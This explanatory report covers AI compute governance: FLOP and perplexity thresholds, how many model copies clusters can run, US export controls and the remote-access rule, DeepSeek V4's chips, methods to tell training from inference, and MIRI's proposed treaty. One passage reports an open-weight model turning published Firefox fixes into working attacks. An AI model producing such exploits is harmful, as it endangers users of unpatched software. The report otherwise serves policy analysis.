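Unlike perplexity, benchmarks of the finished model would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But benchmark results depend on the inference budget and test software, so a legal limit based on them would have to specify both. They are also available only after training, too late for a regulator to use in deciding which training runs to watch.

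OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). An auditor can compare a FLOP count with chip-hours and electricity bills, but only someone with access to the model and the test data can confirm a perplexity score.

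## Governing the hardware that runs models

Limits on training compute apply while a developer is building a model. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with a computer that has enough memory can download and run it, and rules about training cannot stop them. From then on, access depends on how much hardware a copy needs and who owns that hardware.

### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

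In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still the group's latest estimate for consumer hardware.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that fits on the card. About 6.6 GiB of the card's 29.8 GiB of memory goes to the key-value cache for 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 GiB goes to other software. The rest can hold about 40 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. Epoch AI then collected the scores of the best open-weight models up to that size and of the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average gap between the lines.

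| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three rows overlap because the index includes the other two tests. The lag is longest when measured by users' preferences. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks and that the real lag may be somewhat longer. The memory estimate is also generous for reasoning models, because a 20,000-token answer needs a cache of about 15 GiB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

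More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For cybersecurity, the lag in October was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Many of these models are too large for a gaming GPU. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 GB at 4 bits each. Running it requires a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, which is still a tiny fraction of a training cluster.

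The gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall nine months behind. Models that run on consumer hardware would probably fall further behind too, because small open models are often distilled from larger ones.

If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, people may be able to run a similar model at home within about a year, so regulators have roughly that long to prepare. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose released parameters cannot be recalled, has already turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

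### A training cluster turned to running copies

A developer that has just trained a model also has the cluster that trained it. Training took 6PD operations over L seconds, and running a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, takes 2P operations per token. At the same utilisation, the cluster can therefore process:

(6PD ÷ L) ÷ 2P = 3D/L tokens per second

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that is:

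- tokens per second: 3 × 15 × 10¹² ÷ (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 million
- copies at 50 tokens per second each: about 116,000

A "copy" here is one answer or task in progress. Many copies can share one set of parameters in memory.

Neither the model's size nor the number of chips appears in the result. The formula also works for mixture-of-experts models, because active parameters replace P in both halves of the calculation. DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, so its 2,048 chips could run about 190,000 copies of the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 78 days, so its 16,384 chips could run about 138,000 copies. A regulator who counted only chips would expect Meta's cluster to run eight times as many copies as DeepSeek's.

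These figures are upper estimates, because chips rarely reach the same utilisation when generating text as they do in training. As with gpt-oss-120b, the limit is usually how fast the chips can read memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For each step, the rack has to read each user's cache and the 500 GB of parameters. Reading the parameters alone takes about 0.9 milliseconds, even at full memory speed.

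When more users are served at once, they share each read of the parameters, but the chips still have to read each user's cache from memory. After comparing its calculations with 111 real tests, Epoch AI concluded that the chips reach about 30% of their peak memory speed. It lowered its estimate for the rack from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000.

The formula counts tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, only one token in nine is output. The example cluster would then write about 640,000 tokens per second, enough for 13,000 copies instead of 116,000. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Software can avoid some of the work of reading inputs by storing text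 the model has already read.

Even 13,000 copies working around the clock could do a great deal of research or hacking if the model is capable enough. A rule that stopped all new training would leave them running and free the training cluster to run more. The number of copies also depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number of AI agents that could soon exist worldwide at nearly 2 billion, assuming they run on cheap models.

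Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents a country or company could run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in the cache. On this index, one GB300 equals eight of Nvidia's older H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. The index gives modelled estimates, and in a test with Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

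### The dispute over the H20

US export controls on AI chips rely mainly on arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the limits set in October 2023. It peaks at 148 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 15% of the H100's speed. But it reads memory faster than the H100, at 4 trillion bytes per second compared with 3.35 trillion.

Training gpt-oss-120b on H20s would take about 14 million chip-hours at the same utilisation, nearly seven times as many as on H100s. But an H20 would be about 20% faster than an H100 at generating text for a single user.

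The Trump administration began requiring a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant licences. Critics of the sales argued that reasoning models had made inference too valuable to ignore. The chip also suits the part of reinforcement learning in which a model writes answers, so it can contribute to training. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has warned that the company could lose its software developers in China because of export controls, as described in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

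Both sides had a point, but their argument mattered less after January 2026, when the administration approved sales of the H200 to China. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory than the H20. By April, disagreements over the terms had held up shipments.

### The US rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries imported large numbers of chips and sold computing time to China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such arrangements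 since 2023.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if an operator later starts using them to provide such access.

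A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 750 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take just over four months to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

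The limit is less consistent for inference because the unit leaves out memory. A GB300 peaks at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 60,000, so the limit is 200 GB300s. On Epoch AI's index, that many could run as many agents as 1,600 H200s, but the rule's limit for H200s is about 750.

The main licence requirement applies whether the customer trains a model or runs one, but commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt. Under another provision, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier also needs a licence if remote access is used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries.

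The rule will probably restrict training more than the use of finished models. A company can run one copy of a large open-weight model on eight GPUs, far below the limit, though a popular service would need many more. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it has less access to chips, while data centres in the region have spare capacity.

### What trained DeepSeek V4 and what runs it

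DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, the large Pro and the smaller Flash, in April 2026. Reports agree that V4 runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei but disagree about which chips it was trained on.

Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4. Huawei said only that its chips did part of the training for Flash, according to a Reuters report carried in the Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The article adds that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. An unnamed US official said DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls.

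The technical report doesn't establish which chips trained DeepSeek's model. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had checked one of its methods, for dividing a model's experts among chips, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. That check shows only that the method works on both. DeepSeek most likely used a mixture of the two for training, but nobody has published the number of hours on each.

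The evidence on running V4 is much better than the evidence on training it. Huawei said within hours of the release that its whole line of Ascend "SuperNode" systems could run the model, the South China Morning Post reported. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Outsiders can examine that code, but they have only statements about the training.

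Huawei's chips are also moving into training. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training usually takes much less computation than pre-training, so this is a smaller achievement than training the model from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training. DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be a better test because the company reportedly plans to train it on Huawei's chips (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*).

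If those plans succeed, US controls will have less influence over both training and running models. For now, the controls appear to slow training in China more than they limit the running of finished models.

### Telling training from inference

Some rules depend on what chips are doing as well as who has them. Training and inference use hardware differently, so an inspector has several signals for telling them apart. The table shows the typical patterns to expect, given how each process works.

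| Signal | Pre-training | Serving customers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular across the cluster | Mostly among the chips that run one copy | Within each copy, plus transfers of answers and updated parameters |
| What limits speed | Mostly arithmetic | Often memory, when writing | Often memory when writing, arithmetic when learning |
| Power use | Steady for weeks | Varies with demand | Fairly steady |
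| Where the output goes | Into the model's parameters | To customers | To the chips that update the parameters |

Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, describe a simple first test: if a customer rents tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them for long enough, it has probably carried out a large training run. The size of the cluster and the rental period also put an upper limit on the training compute. More detailed measurements from the machines could narrow the estimate.

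Software can combine signals such as power, network traffic and memory activity to identify AI training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that did this with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The result applies to data centres whose operators cooperate. Power readings alone are much less useful, because climate simulations and other scientific work can look like AI training, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

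A classifier that detects training runs with 95% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when training is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 workloads are training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It would correctly flag about 10 training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other workloads, so five of every six alarms would be false. A classifier can help inspectors decide where to look, but they would need records or a visit to confirm what it flagged.

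Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of its computation is inference. An inspector who saw only the 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's training games would see a model running but no updates to its parameters.

To recognise this as training, the inspector would need to know where the output went and whether the chips regularly received new parameters. A reinforcement learning system sends answers back to the training software and receives updated parameters as it learns, while a customer service system sends answers to customers and may keep the same parameters for weeks. Measurements of arithmetic and power do not show this difference, so inspectors may need to see how the software connects the machines.

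### Finding undeclared training runs

Checking a declared run is easier than showing that no others exist. Erben and colleagues propose two ways to look for undeclared runs. One is to require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The other is to keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using company announcements, mandatory reports and records of large chip sales. Satellite images and energy data could help find clusters missing from the map.

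Both methods are more practical for frontier training than for smaller runs, because few organisations have clusters large enough for the biggest models. The methods identify which organisations could have trained such a model, but a regulator would still have to find out whether any of them did. Whistleblower protections can help, since employees may know about a training run that no outside measurement has revealed.

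Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle for the EU than technology. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. This would help honest developers show their figures are correct, but it would do little to find a developer that had declared nothing. Erben and colleagues treat monitoring without the owner's consent as a last resort because it is intrusive.

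### MIRI's proposed treaty

Distinguishing training from inference matters most under a treaty that bans large training runs but allows existing models to keep running. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods.

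| Training compute | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the hardware limit supports the ban on training above that amount. It gives less support to the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about 18 days.

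The hardware limit affects inference differently. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. People could therefore keep using models as large as Kimi K2.6 without monitoring, but each group of chips could run only a limited number of copies. This fits the proposal's aim of stopping further progress while preserving access to current AI.

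Inspectors at the monitored facilities would first have to determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have little time to do so, because a facility with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three days and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about a month. A monthly report that gave only the number of chip-hours would arrive too late and would not show whether the chips had been used for training.

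The accounting matters just as much for reinforcement learning. If a run had the same proportions as AlphaGo Zero, only about 2 × 10²¹ of its 10²⁴ operations would go to updating parameters. If the treaty counted only those operations, a run at the ban's limit would fall below the monitoring threshold. The treaty would need an explicit rule for inference that produces training data, and inspectors would need enough information to apply it.

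Scher and colleagues also accept that FLOP limits would not be enough, because better methods make models more capable at the same training compute. They therefore propose restricting some AI research as well, which raises harder questions about intrusion and scientific freedom than counting chips does. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, that it would mean losing useful AI, and that verification could expose sensitive information.

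Initially, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to take over some of the inspectors' work, which would allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari notes that they exist for debugging, not for enforcing a treaty. Ansari also cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A treaty that began today would depend mainly on human inspectors for at least its first five years.
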